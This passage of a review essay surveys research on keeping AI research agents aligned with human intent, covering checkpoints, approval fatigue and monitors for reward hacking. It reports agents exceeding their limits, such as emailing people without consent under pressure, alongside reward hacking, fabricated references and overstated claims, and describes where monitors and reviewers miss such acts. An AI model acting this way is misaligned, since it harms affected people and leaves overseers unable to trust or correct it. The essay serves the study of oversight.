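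Menon and colleagues also varied the wording in these takeovers. In the more explicit version, they told the agent that it must use the entire budget for the goal, including the stocks it already held. This fixed the problem for GPT-5-mini but made little difference to most other models. The setting also mattered, since most models recovered fully when they took over a simulated emergency-room queue. In a research pipeline, one agent often continues another's work, so a clear instruction may have to overcome a long record of earlier agents doing something else.

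### A small firm that never wrote down its rules

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) has the sharpest contrast. It simulates a Hong Kong asset management firm with 38 staff, where an agent emails quarterly results to clients. The agent was allowed to contact only existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. One version of the prompt stated these three conditions. The other said only that the agent helps with client communications and reporting, which Voroshilov considers typical of how small firms set up such tools.

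In the main comparison, 14 of the 415 people in the database met all three conditions. A manager kept complaining that the agent had reached too few people, but never gave permission to break a rule. In the most forceful message, the manager demanded "a serious number by end of day."

| Purpose in the prompt | Complaints from the manager | Runs that searched too widely | Runs that emailed people outside the rules |
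|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 3 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Stated | 6 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Not stated | 6 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The study's abstract compares the 2 breaches with the 13, but those runs had different amounts of pressure. Under equal pressure, the comparison is 4 against 13. That is still a large effect for one sentence of instructions, and it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the worst run without the stated purpose, the agent emailed 220 people, 131 of whom had no demonstrable record of consent.

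Even with the purpose stated, the agent was unreliable. It broke the rules in 2 of 15 runs after three complaints, and in every run it searched for people it wasn't allowed to contact. Someone who checked only the sent emails would have missed most of this. The emails were well written and accurate, so reading them one by one would not have revealed that they had gone to the wrong people.

Which rule the agents dropped depended on the firm's records. With one version of the database, they dropped the rule that clients be professional investors but kept the rule requiring consent. With another, dropping the investor rule would have added only 11 people, and agents dropped the consent rule in all 15 runs. The person who writes the rules may not be able to predict which one agents will be most likely to drop.

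Voroshilov also tested ways of enforcing the rules. In one set of 15 runs, the agent saw the purpose again at every turn and software checked each email before sending it. The agent still searched too widely in 11 runs but never tried to email anyone outside the rules. With the software check but without the purpose, the agent tried to send a forbidden email between two and twelve times per run. The software stopped every attempt, but in two runs the agent emailed nobody, not even the clients who should have received their results.

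These figures come from one task at one invented firm, run mainly on DeepSeek's chat model. Voroshilov designed the controls, judged the breaches alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. Others can check the counts using the published logs and code, which makes the contrast more credible than the proposed remedy's perfect record.

Explicit prohibitions have had mixed results in research runs. In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that agents rarely reward-hacked when the instructions forbade it. In BaitBench, a rule against shortcuts only slightly reduced how often agents took them. A prohibition may therefore work until breaking it becomes the easiest way to get a good score.

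### Could the agent ask about the rest?

A deeper objection to relying on the launch is that no one can write a specification that covers every case. A person would have to predict every obstacle and loophole in a run of thousands of choices. Krcah's second formula for jumping creatures and the hacks in the weak-to-strong project show how hard that is. People also start research because they don't know the answer, and Wen and colleagues point out that people may not yet know the field well enough to ask the right question.

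Specifications are still useful. The small firm's three conditions covered most of what mattered, and writing them down took one sentence. The objection applies to the remaining cases, where an agent could ask the person what to do. The person would then need to settle only the questions that come up, and would know the relevant facts when doing so.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well coding agents can make up for a vague task description by asking questions. Agents worked on 500 real software problems with the full description, a vague summary, or the summary plus a simulated user who had the full description and could answer questions. All six models solved more problems when they could ask questions than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as it did with the full description, and two older Claude models solved about 80% as many.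 Two weaker models, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1, solved 59% and 54% as many.

Asking questions recovers much of what a vague request loses, but in this test it never fully replaced a good description, partly because agents asked for the wrong things. Some asked where to find files they could have located themselves, and Qwen 3 Coder sometimes searched for the files even after being told where they were.

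The agents also almost always went ahead with the vague summary unless they were explicitly told to ask questions. Even when Vijayvargiya and colleagues encouraged questions, most models were poor at distinguishing a vague description from a complete one. Claude Sonnet 4 did this correctly 89% of the time, so a good model can do it, and a person can get some of the benefit now by adding a line to the prompt that tells the agent to ask.

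The simulated user in these experiments always replied and had the complete description. In Voroshilov's simulation, by contrast, when the agent asked how far to widen its search, the manager replied, "Use your judgement, you've got the data in front of you." Questions can't settle what the request left unspecified if the person won't decide, or doesn't know what they want until they see some results.

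Questions can also stall an overnight run like Karpathy's until morning. A person could allow questions only about certain decisions, such as dropping the method under test or changing how the run is scored. Someone would then have to be available to answer, as in other experiments where research runs had human checkpoints.

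## Experiments that add human checkpoints during the run

When an agent asks questions, a person controls only the decisions the agent raises. A checkpoint stops the pipeline whether or not the agent notices a problem.

The largest experiment on human checkpoints comes from economics. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran an AI research pipeline 280 times, some with human checkpoints and some without.

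### Three gates in an economics pipeline

The pipeline, called HLER, starts from a dataset, proposes a question about cause and effect, analyzes the data and drafts a paper. All runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the full design, the pipeline stops three times for a researcher to choose the question, review the identification strategy (the argument for reading a pattern in the data as cause and effect) and decide whether to publish. The first two decisions come before the researcher can see the final estimates, so nobody can pick a question or method because it gives an attractive answer. An earlier version, described in *HLER* (2026), did not stop for review of the identification strategy.

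The main experiment compared 100 runs of the full design with 100 runs of a baseline that moved from stage to stage without stopping. Both used four datasets: the health records of UK Biobank, a Chinese survey of health and nutrition, a Chinese survey of people aged 45 and over, and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three experts judged each run, and the majority view counted:

| Judgment | Full design | Baseline |
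|---|---|---|
| The data can answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| The identification strategy is credible | 65% | 31% |
| The text matches the results | 78% | 29% |
| The run had a critical failure | 16% | 72% |

The difference in critical failures is far too large to be due to chance. A better model doesn't explain it either, because both versions used the same model and gave their shared reasoning agents the same prompts.

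In one run, the pipeline set out to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, using city dwellers as the comparison group. This works only if inflammation was changing similarly in both groups before the scheme began, and a standard test run by the pipeline's fixed code showed that it wasn't. Early drafts understated the problem, but later rounds of AI review made it explicit. At the last checkpoint, the researcher refused to publish based on that evidence.

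### How much of the gain came from people

The other big difference between the two versions is that the language model in the baseline writes its own programs to prepare the data and estimate the effects, while the full design uses fixed code. The drop from 72% to 16% therefore reflects both changes together.

Zhu and colleagues used the other 80 runs to separate them, on the two Chinese surveys. Each combination had 20 runs, with these critical failures:

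| Analysis code | With human gates | Without human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) |
| Written by the model | 9 (45%) | 14 (70%) |

Altogether, 13 of the 40 runs with gates failed, compared with 21 of the 40 without. If gates made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 11% of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. With fixed code, 11 runs failed, compared with 23 without it, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 1% of the time. The evidence that fixed code helps is stronger than the evidence that gates do, but 80 runs are too few to establish which helps more.

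Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the gates and the fixed code reinforce each other. Removing the gates alone raised the failure rate by 15 points and removing the fixed code alone raised it by 25, while removing both raised it by 50, ten points more than the separate increases combined. But those ten points amount to two runs out of 20, and Zhu and colleagues rightly call the finding exploratory.

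The types of failure offer some further support for gates. In the main experiment, invented references and other fabrications were the chief problem in 21 baseline runs but only three runs of the full design. A person who reads the paper before publication can catch invented references that fixed analysis code can't prevent. Software may explain part of this difference too, because the full design also had AI approval agents at its gates and the baseline didn't.

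### Counting the papers that nobody published

The scoring also favors gates. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the researcher found a serious flaw and withheld the paper, but the baseline had no way to withhold one. Under this rule, a researcher who rejected every paper would have a failure rate of zero.

The rule makes sense because a false claim in a withheld paper misleads nobody, and a run costs only about a dollar and takes about 25 minutes. The 16% is the right figure for readers of economics. But a withheld paper doesn't give the person who launched the run the answer they wanted.

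Zhu and colleagues don't report how many papers the gates stopped, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. In the full design, 35 runs lacked a credible identification strategy, but only 16 runs counted as failures. At least 19 of the 35 therefore didn't count as failures, most likely because the researcher withheld the paper. Someone who launched 100 runs would have received a sound paper from at most 65 with the full design and from 28 with the baseline. That is still a large improvement, but the increase in sound papers is closer to twofold than to the fourfold drop in failures.

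The experts weren't supposed to know which version had produced each run. But only the full design had gates, so a record that ended with a researcher refusing to publish showed which version it came from. Knowing this may have led the experts to judge such runs more kindly or more harshly.

### A formula for dividing attention

Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of how a researcher should divide limited attention. For each block of work, the researcher spends a share λ at a gate for that block and the rest on general oversight of the whole workflow. The quality of the block is

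Q = Q₀ × e^(z(1 − λ)) × e^(−c × n × e^(−aλ)).

Q₀ is the quality before any oversight. The middle factor is the benefit of general oversight, and z is how productive that oversight is. The last factor is the loss from having to coordinate the n candidate outputs the agent generates, and a, the productivity of the gate, is how fast attention there reduces that loss. The shape parameter c describes how candidate quality varies, from a few candidates being much better than the rest when c is low to all of them being much alike when it is high.

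More attention at the gate reduces the loss but leaves less for general oversight. Quality is highest where the two effects balance, which happens when z = c × n × a × e^(−aλ). Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/a) × ln(c × n × a ÷ z).

With a = 4, z = 2, n = 5 and c = 2, this is ln(20) ÷ 4, or about 0.75, so the researcher should spend three quarters of their attention at the gate. If the gate were twice as productive (a = 8), the share would fall to 0.46, because less attention would achieve nearly the same result.

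In the model, having no gate is best when c × n × a is at most z. In the example, that would require the gate's productivity to fall from 4 to 0.2 or below. The formula can also give a share above 1. With a = 1 it gives 1.61, and the researcher does best by spending all their attention at the gate.

These recommendations depend heavily on the last factor in the equation for quality. With the numbers in the example and no attention at the gate, that factor divides quality by about 22,000. Zhu and colleagues assume that only gates, not general oversight, can reduce this loss. They also assume that the loss grows in proportion to both n and c, although it isn't obvious why candidates of similar quality should be harder to coordinate. They chose this form as the simplest that fitted their argument. The model also omits the delays that gates can cause and the chance that a tired reviewer will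 approve a bad plan.

Nobody has measured a, z, n or c for a real pipeline, so a researcher can't yet use the formula to plan a day. The experiment could check one of the model's predictions, that the full design should help most on data least familiar to the language model. As a rough measure of familiarity, Zhu and colleagues counted mentions of each dataset in PubMed, a database of medical papers. The Qing registers had two mentions and the largest drop in failures, from 88% to 16%. But among the other three datasets, the one with the fewest mentions had the smallest drop. The evidence for the prediction therefore comes from a single dataset, which wasn't included in the 80 runs that separated the effect of gates from that of fixed code.

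### A few comments on the code

An older system shows more directly what people contribute. *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (Ifargan, Hafner, Kishony and colleagues, 2024) describes data-to-paper, which guides language models through 17 steps from a dataset to a finished paper. The system can run alone in autopilot mode or in copilot mode, where a person can comment on the product of a step and the model then revises it.

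They checked the resulting papers by hand for major errors:

| Task | Human comments | Papers with major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple health and social network data, with a goal chosen by the model | None | 2 of 10 |
| Infections among health workers, recorded in two linked files | None | 4 of 4 |
| Predicting how deep to place a child's breathing tube, comparing many methods | None | 9 of 10 |
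| The same prediction task, comparing many methods | A few per run | 0 of 3 |

On the infection data, the model working alone joined the two files incorrectly or mishandled the time intervals. With about 15 short comments from a person, it produced a sound paper. On the breathing-tube task, a few comments were enough, mostly when the model was writing code. Three runs with comments is a very small sample, but all three succeeded. That would be unlikely if the comments had no effect, since nine out of ten runs without them failed.

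Narrowing the request at launch worked almost as well. When Ifargan and colleagues asked for the same study with fewer methods to compare, the error rate without human comments fell from 90% to between 10% and 20%. Someone who can accept a narrower study may not need to steer the run, but the full comparison still requires it.

The comments may also have been unusually good. The breathing-tube study had already been published, so the person commenting had a correct analysis to compare with, which a researcher with a new question would not have. Ifargan and colleagues also stress that copiloting depends strongly on the person's expertise. The models are from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, and current ones would probably not need help to join two files.

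### Outside reviewers and the people steering

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) describes a pipeline of language-model agents that act as a doctoral student, a postdoc, a professor and an engineer. In autonomous mode, they go from an idea to a report without stopping. In co-pilot mode, a person checks the work after every stage and either lets the pipeline continue or has the agents repeat the stage with written advice.

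Outside reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 3.8 out of 10 and the co-piloted papers 4.38. The gain was largest for technical quality and soundness, while scores for significance and contribution hardly changed. Both averages were well below 5.85, the typical score for papers accepted at NeurIPS.

The people who had steered the agents were less satisfied. They rated the experiments 2.38 out of 5, compared with 3.2 from reviewers of autonomous papers made with the same model. *Agent Laboratory* reports that the participants attributed this to the difficulty of getting the agents to carry out their exact vision for the project.

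Different people gave these two ratings, and the pattern of the averages suggests that only four researchers steered the runs, so the ratings alone are weak evidence. But the disagreement makes sense, because only the person who steered the run can see how far the paper is from what they wanted. Checkpoints might therefore improve a paper without bringing it much closer to what the researcher intended, and most studies of checkpoints measure only paper quality.

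### Advice written in advance

Having a person approve every stage might seem the safest choice. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, tested this with a 23-stage pipeline on ten machine-learning topics. They varied the stages at which the pipeline received advice and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10:

| Stages with advice | Usable papers from 10 topics | Accepted papers | Average score |
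|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Three fixed gates | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| Three early stages | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| Three late stages | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Those same early and late stages | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| All 23 | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted advice works better than either full automation or approval at every step. They report acceptance rates of 87.5% for targeted advice, 25% for full automation and 50% for approval at every step, but these rates leave out runs that produced no usable paper. Across all ten topics, seven papers were accepted with targeted advice and five with approval at every step.

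It is also unclear why approving every stage would make the papers worse. The version with advice at all 23 stages received the same advice at the six selected stages and only an approval at most of the others. Liu and colleagues think the extra approvals added noise, but the difference could also be luck. In a separate test without any advice, they ran each topic three times and kept the best paper, which raised the average score to 5.62, above that of the version with advice at every stage.

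One topic shows how good advice can help. The pipeline had to compare ways of testing a model on a small dataset. Without advice, all eight methods had identical errors of zero, and the pipeline wrote a paper about them anyway. An automatic check had correctly confirmed that every number in the paper came from a real run, but the results couldn't show which method was best. With advice at six stages, the pipeline received a reminder to make sure the methods gave different results, and the finished paper contained a real comparison.

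However, Liu and colleagues used scripted advice instead of live participants, so no person was watching either run. The experiment shows that well-placed advice can help, but not that people would notice the problems and give it in time. Much of the advice could have gone into the instructions at launch, as could the advice that helped AutoBenchmark in its sixth round.

### Ten interventions from idea to paper

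Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), a group at MIT, estimate in *pAI/MSc* that turning a strong idea into a solid paper on machine-learning theory still takes about 1,000 prompts to an AI system. They aim to do it with at most ten "steers," which are deliberate human interventions that change the direction, constraints or scope of a run.

Their system sends the work through 23 specialized agents in a fixed order, with automatic checks. For example, an AI reviewer can't give more than 4 points to a draft that has unfinished sections or lacks critical results. Earlier versions often kept editing long after the work was good enough, and sometimes made it worse. The current version is meant to stop when more rounds would add little, and ask a person for direction.

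Abdelmoneum and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet measured whether the system reduces steering or produces good science. The figure of ten is a target, and they still expect a person to judge whether the paper is new and correct.

The number of interventions is also a poor measure of control, because some matter far more than others. In *Pando* (2026), a research agent worked for 25.5 hours on methods for finding out how a model reaches its answers, and received 22 human inputs. Several only restarted the agent or reminded it to keep its log. In the most important one, people encouraged it to try radical approaches after almost four hours of small adjustments, though the agent came up with the successful approach itself. When the agent proposed changing the inputs to the model under study, people told it that the rules didn't allow this. Without that reply, it might have solved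 a different problem.

People can also steer an agent more than they intend to. During the ten-week run in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, the researchers left every choice of hypothesis to the agent. But when they asked for bolder ideas and listed five possible directions as examples, the agent went on to test adaptations of all five.

A low count of steers can mean that the agents understood what the person wanted, or that nobody was looking. The count also leaves out some real control. If a researcher reads a plan carefully and approves it, that isn't a steer by the MIT definition, because nothing changed.

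### Gates without a fixed workflow

A pipeline can require human approval without prescribing a workflow. For example, an agent could work however it likes but need approval before dropping the method under test. People sometimes object to checkpoints on the ground that structure holds agents back. The best evidence for this objection comes from the weak-to-strong project, where Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse with a fixed workflow than with none. That workflow told agents what to do and in what order, but it didn't make them wait for anyone's approval.

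If anything, the experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that gates help agents rather than hinder them. It didn't test the effect of a fixed workflow, because both versions followed much the same sequence of stages. The MIT system relies on a fixed workflow and automatic checks, and people can intervene if they choose.

Gates can also work without people. *ResearchLoop* (2026) tested one that requires evidence for each claim in an agent's report. Across 16 software-engineering tasks, removing this gate raised the share of unsupported claims by 5.4 percentage points. Such a rule suits claims that software can check against a log. It wouldn't have helped with the eight identical methods, because the log supported every number.

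A gate also gives a person more control than a comment does, because the run stops there and the person can end it. Arcadia's agents went back to resubmitting their blog post after each of three human interventions, which was possible because the run never stopped.

The main drawback of a gate is the wait. An HLER run is short enough for a researcher to stay at their desk for all three decisions, but a gate can stall an overnight run, just as a question can. Some designers accept this delay without evidence that gates make the results more accurate. *meta-pipe* (2026), a pipeline that finds medical studies and combines their results, has five mandatory gates. The paper describes them as a way to build trust on questions where no earlier review exists to check against, and leaves it to a future study to test whether human oversight makes the pipeline more or less accurate.

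## Proposals for checkpoints, and evidence on the people who would staff them

A checkpoint pauses the pipeline, so designers have to choose a few decisions to put one at. The main proposals address different ways a person's intent can be lost, and several rely more on software than on a reviewer.

| Safeguard | Loss of intent it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves the question, design and claims | Specification gaps, and papers that claim too much | The reviewer approves a bad plan |
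| An evaluator that the pipeline cannot change | Tampering with the score | Honest optimization of a poor proxy |
| A final test on new datasets | Lucky scores, and methods that exploit quirks of one dataset | The new data have the same quirks |
| An analysis plan fixed in advance | Choosing a measure or comparison after seeing the results | The agent follows a plan that has turned out to be bad |
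| Records that tie each claim to its evidence | Write-ups that don't match the work | True claims that don't answer the question |
| Renewed approval when the budget, scope or objective changes | Specification drift | Nobody notices that something has changed |

The three gates that Zhu and colleagues tested are an example of approving the question, design and claims. *Automated Machine Learning Research via Agentic Exploration with Human Oversight* proposes a narrower role for people. Its pipeline invents neural network components, and people verify the evaluation. The paper also explores training a model to predict which ideas will succeed, so that the pipeline can test those first. That would save computing time, but a person who checks only evaluations would never see a good idea that the model wrongly ranked last.

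An evaluator outside the agent's reach needs no reviewer during the run. In AutoBenchmark, where an agent builds benchmarks, software records a digital fingerprint of every source document that Li and colleagues supply and keeps a read-only copy. Extra models also attempt the tasks, but the agent never sees their results, so it can't tailor the tasks to those models' weaknesses. Protections like these make tampering harder, but they don't make a poor score a better measure.

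The weak-to-strong researchers recommended a final test on new datasets, which can expose some misleading scores. Someone has to choose those datasets with the intended use in mind, because the same tricks will work on data with the same quirks.

Fixing the analysis plan in advance limits a different kind of luck. Suppose an agent compares two equally good training methods on five measures, and each comparison has a 5% chance of showing a difference by accident. If the measures are independent, the chance that at least one shows a difference is

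1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

An agent that picks its measure after seeing the results can report a false discovery almost a quarter of the time, compared with 5% for one that named its measure beforehand. But research plans sometimes need to change, as when a test showed that the jailbreak detector didn't work. A reasonable rule would let the agent amend its plan if it records the reason before seeing further results.

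Renewed approval is easiest to enforce for budgets, because software can count GPU-hours and stop the run. Software can also compare the planned experiments with the ones that ran. A change of objective is harder to detect, because the code may still run and produce a score, though a goal check-in like Arcadia's might help. The approval also has to come from a person, because in the shadow evaluations a subagent could override the rule that required a long exploration.

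### Tying each claim to its evidence

A reviewer who has to approve a paper's claims needs a quick way to find the evidence for them. Rasheed and colleagues call a research agent auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than the agent spent producing them, and without rerunning experiments. The AI Scientist's paper on energy efficiency fails this standard. It claimed an improvement even though its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, and evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to reconstruct how that claim came about.

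Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph that records which reasoning uses each source and which claims rest on that reasoning. Its links also show where sources contradict a claim. Four measures assess how easily people can audit the result.

Suppose a report makes 20 claims. If 18 can be traced all the way back to a source, its provenance coverage is 18 ÷ 20, or 0.9. If it cites sources 25 times and the source supports the claim in 20 cases, its provenance soundness is 0.8. A report with high coverage and low soundness would cite real sources that often don't support its claims. If its sources conflict on four points and the report mentions only one, its contradiction transparency is 0.25. Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim, perhaps six minutes.

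Rasheed and colleagues propose software that checks claims while the agent is still writing and keeps unverified ones out of later work. Critics object that ordinary logs are enough and that graphs cost too much. Rasheed and colleagues reply convincingly to the first objection that logs record what an agent did but not why it treated a result as support for a claim. Their reply on cost is less convincing. They cite systems in which graphs made agents cheaper and more successful, but those graphs helped agents solve tasks, and the savings may not carry over to graphs meant for auditors.

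In their example, the soundness score comes from software that estimates whether one text implies another, and that software could misread a source just as the agent did. Still, automated checks can catch some of these problems. In AutoBenchmark, an AI judge found that an agent had cited a textbook chapter on causal inference but had saved a university's home page instead. Because the claim had a source and the source had a file, finding the mistake required opening the file.

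### Placing checkpoints in a small loop

Suppose a conservation group has 12,000 photos from automatic cameras at 20 forest sites. It wants software that recognizes lynx at sites where it has not yet put cameras. It launches an overnight loop of 100 five-minute experiments, in which an agent edits the training program and keeps any change that raises accuracy on validation photos. The group could use four checkpoints:

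| Checkpoint | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer decides | What the reviewer can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The question, the score, how the plan divides the photos, and sample photos with their sites | Whether a high score would mean what the group wants | Everything, since nothing has run |
| When the agent asks to change the data, score, method or budget | The request, the reason for it, and any results so far | Whether to allow the change | Any code change, but not the time spent on it |
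| Before the final test | The number of experiments, the leading candidates' scores over several seeds, and their code changes | Which one candidate to test | The choice, until the test begins |
| Before use | Results for each test site, and the log entry behind each claim | Whether to use the software, and where | The software, but not actions people have taken because of it |

Before launch, the plan divides the photos at random, which puts photos from the same site in both the training and validation sets. A network could then score well by learning which backgrounds tend to have lynx in front of them. The reviewer knows the group cares about new sites, so she divides the photos by site instead. Twelve sites go to training, four to validation and four to a final test. She keeps the test photos and the scoring code on a machine the agent can't reach.

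At two in the morning, the agent finds that accuracy rises when it leaves out the dark photos, so it asks to exclude them. While it waits, it continues with experiments that need no approval. In the morning, the reviewer refuses the request because lynx are active mainly in poor light and the group needs software that works then, a requirement nobody had thought to write down.

The reviewer then reads the leading candidates' code changes and picks one for the final test. If she tested ten and kept the best, the four test sites would no longer provide an independent check, and the group would need photos from new sites.

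The chosen candidate was right on 91% of validation photos. On the test sites, which have equal numbers of photos, it scores 93%, 90%, 88% and 73%, an average of 86%. The average looks acceptable, but the reviewer opens the photos from the worst site and sees that its camera is high in a tree. She approves the software only for cameras near the ground.

These reviews might take two hours in total. Approving all 100 experiments at two minutes each would take more than three hours, spread across the night, and the reviewer might be approving almost anything by the end.

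### People approve commands but question plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides an unusually large amount of data on how people respond to repeated approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, but a bored person may approve a command without trusting the system.

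Users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. To test whether people pay attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

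Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky), instead of the user, reviews commands. It blocked 937, or 89.0%. Testers rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The testers and the classifier therefore seem to have trouble with some of the same commands, which makes a person less useful as a second check.

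Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than researchers working on their own projects would. But the drop over a session is a serious warning for anyone who plans to have a person approve every step.

Users scrutinize plans much more, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents. Some of these users probably hadn't found a mistake and just wanted something else, but a checkpoint meant to protect a person's intent should bring out that kind of objection. This supports having people review a few plans instead of many commands, although nobody planted bad plans to test how many of them users would catch.

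Too many requests can also lead people to remove the checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have bypassed them or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users give Claude more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They may have learned when it needs watching or stopped paying attention.

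Auto mode is a sensible replacement for approving commands, but not for a research checkpoint. Its classifier checks for destructive or irreversible actions and for actions outside the user's environment. The robotics company Nuro uses auto mode for overnight research agents that raise evaluation scores and return code for review in the morning. The classifier might stop such an agent from deleting a database, but it doesn't check whether the agent is rerunning an unchanged method until it gets a lucky score.

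### Who can judge a research proposal?

A reviewer who approves a research question has to judge the project before there are any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can do this for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by a model from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who felt strongly confident.

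The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. For the human estimate, Baig and colleagues randomly picked one score for each proposal from those given by researchers outside the discussion that decided the preference, then checked how often the preferred proposal scored higher. The two scores in a pair could come from different people, so 77% is only a rough guide to how well one expert would do. In the 50 pairs where the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, the preferred one scored higher 83% of the time.

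With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically score within about five points of 50%, so even a score of 60% is weak evidence of skill. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent tests.

Fable 5 seems to judge less accurately when both proposals answer the same prompt. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing proposals for the same prompt focus too much on how well each one answers it. Eighteen pairs are too few to settle whether this weakness is real, but it would matter because a pipeline usually has to choose among several proposals for the same question.

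The human reviewers had trouble too. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before discussion, and 68% after discussion when counting only strong preferences. The higher figure leaves out close or uncertain cases, which a reviewer at a real checkpoint can't skip. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, so having two reviewers talk before approving an expensive project looks worthwhile. More time might also help. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that reviewers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither the reviewers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

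Expert agreement also differs from the intent of the person who launches a run. That person may want to pursue an idea that most experts would rank second, and a checkpoint should let them. They know best what they want to learn, even if they are no better than others at predicting which project will succeed.

At such a checkpoint, the agent's recommendation deserves little weight. In *rTaste* (2026), agents received a recent paper on language processing with its code, proposed five inexpensive experiments, predicted the outcomes and ranked the proposals. Their predictions were better than a simple base rate, but their reading and searching gave them no measurable advantage over a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the written proposals. The study also found no evidence that an agent's top-ranked experiment was better than the first one it wrote down. A reviewer would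 therefore benefit from seeing all five proposals, not just the agent's choice.

Asking several AI models may not provide independent opinions. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) used 80 comparisons from 19 machine-learning papers to test which research direction models would pursue next. The models' choices differed from those of the papers' authors in recurring ways, such as favoring scaling up or generalizing a result, and the models shared some of these preferences. The authors' choices weren't necessarily the best, but if models share a preference for scaling up, their agreement is weak evidence that scaling up is right.

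### Finding one bad command among hundreds

Before the final test, the reviewer needs to know how the leading candidate got its score. Few people will read the whole log, so an AI monitor will often read it for them. HackBench, the Meta test built by Li and colleagues, measures how well monitors do this on logs with a median length over a million characters.

A monitor lists the commands that it considers reward hacking. Precision is the share of those commands that really are hacks, and recall is the share of all the hacks that it found. F1 combines the two:

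F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a log contains one hack and the monitor flags it along with one innocent command, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Averaged across the logs, the best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the hacks (recall), and 70% of its flags were correct (precision). GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the hacks, but only 55% of its flags were correct.

HackBench contains 41 logs with natural hacks and 128 in which a model inserted hacks and adjusted later output to match. The natural hacks probably make the test easier than real monitoring, because GPT-5.6 Sol did the first search for them and any it missed were unlikely to be included. Every log contains a hack, so the results don't show how often monitors would accuse an agent that had done nothing wrong. They also don't show whether people would do better, because HackBench scores only AI models.

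The way Li and colleagues built their test suggests that pointing reviewers to specific commands could help them. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked whether the inserted commands counted as hacking, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed. Yet as monitors, both models had F1 scores of only 51 to 52 out of 100. Judging a command that someone has pointed out is apparently much easier than finding it among hundreds.

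A checkpoint could start with a list, made by ordinary software, of every change to the data, the scoring code and the set of runs included in the final result. A reviewer with that list would probably notice an agent that edited the scoring code to report its best seed instead of the average, an example from HackBench. The list would help less with an agent that adjusted its predictions to match the known balance of categories in the test set, because that change can look like ordinary modeling code.

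### The cost of waiting for a person

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review work as fast as Claude produces it. It reports that this has already happened with code review. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The essay explains the problem with Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process that hasn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose review takes 20% of a project's time, and agents make everything else ten times faster. The whole project then becomes

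1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.6

times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could make it only five times faster unless review speeds up too. A company under competitive pressure therefore has a strong reason to shorten reviews or hand them to software.

Anthropic already has a Claude reviewer read proposed changes to its code, and estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had reached users despite the existing process, so catching a third is valuable. But the reviewer would still have missed most of them, and a departure from what a researcher wanted is usually harder to define than a coding bug.

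In the bottleneck argument, people mainly inspect finished work. They can also steer research during the work by choosing which lines to pursue, adding unwritten knowledge and stopping work on dead ends. Steering matters most in exploratory research, where there may be no finished result to check against and one early mistake can invalidate every experiment that builds on it. Someone who reads only the final report may never learn which promising ideas the agents left out.

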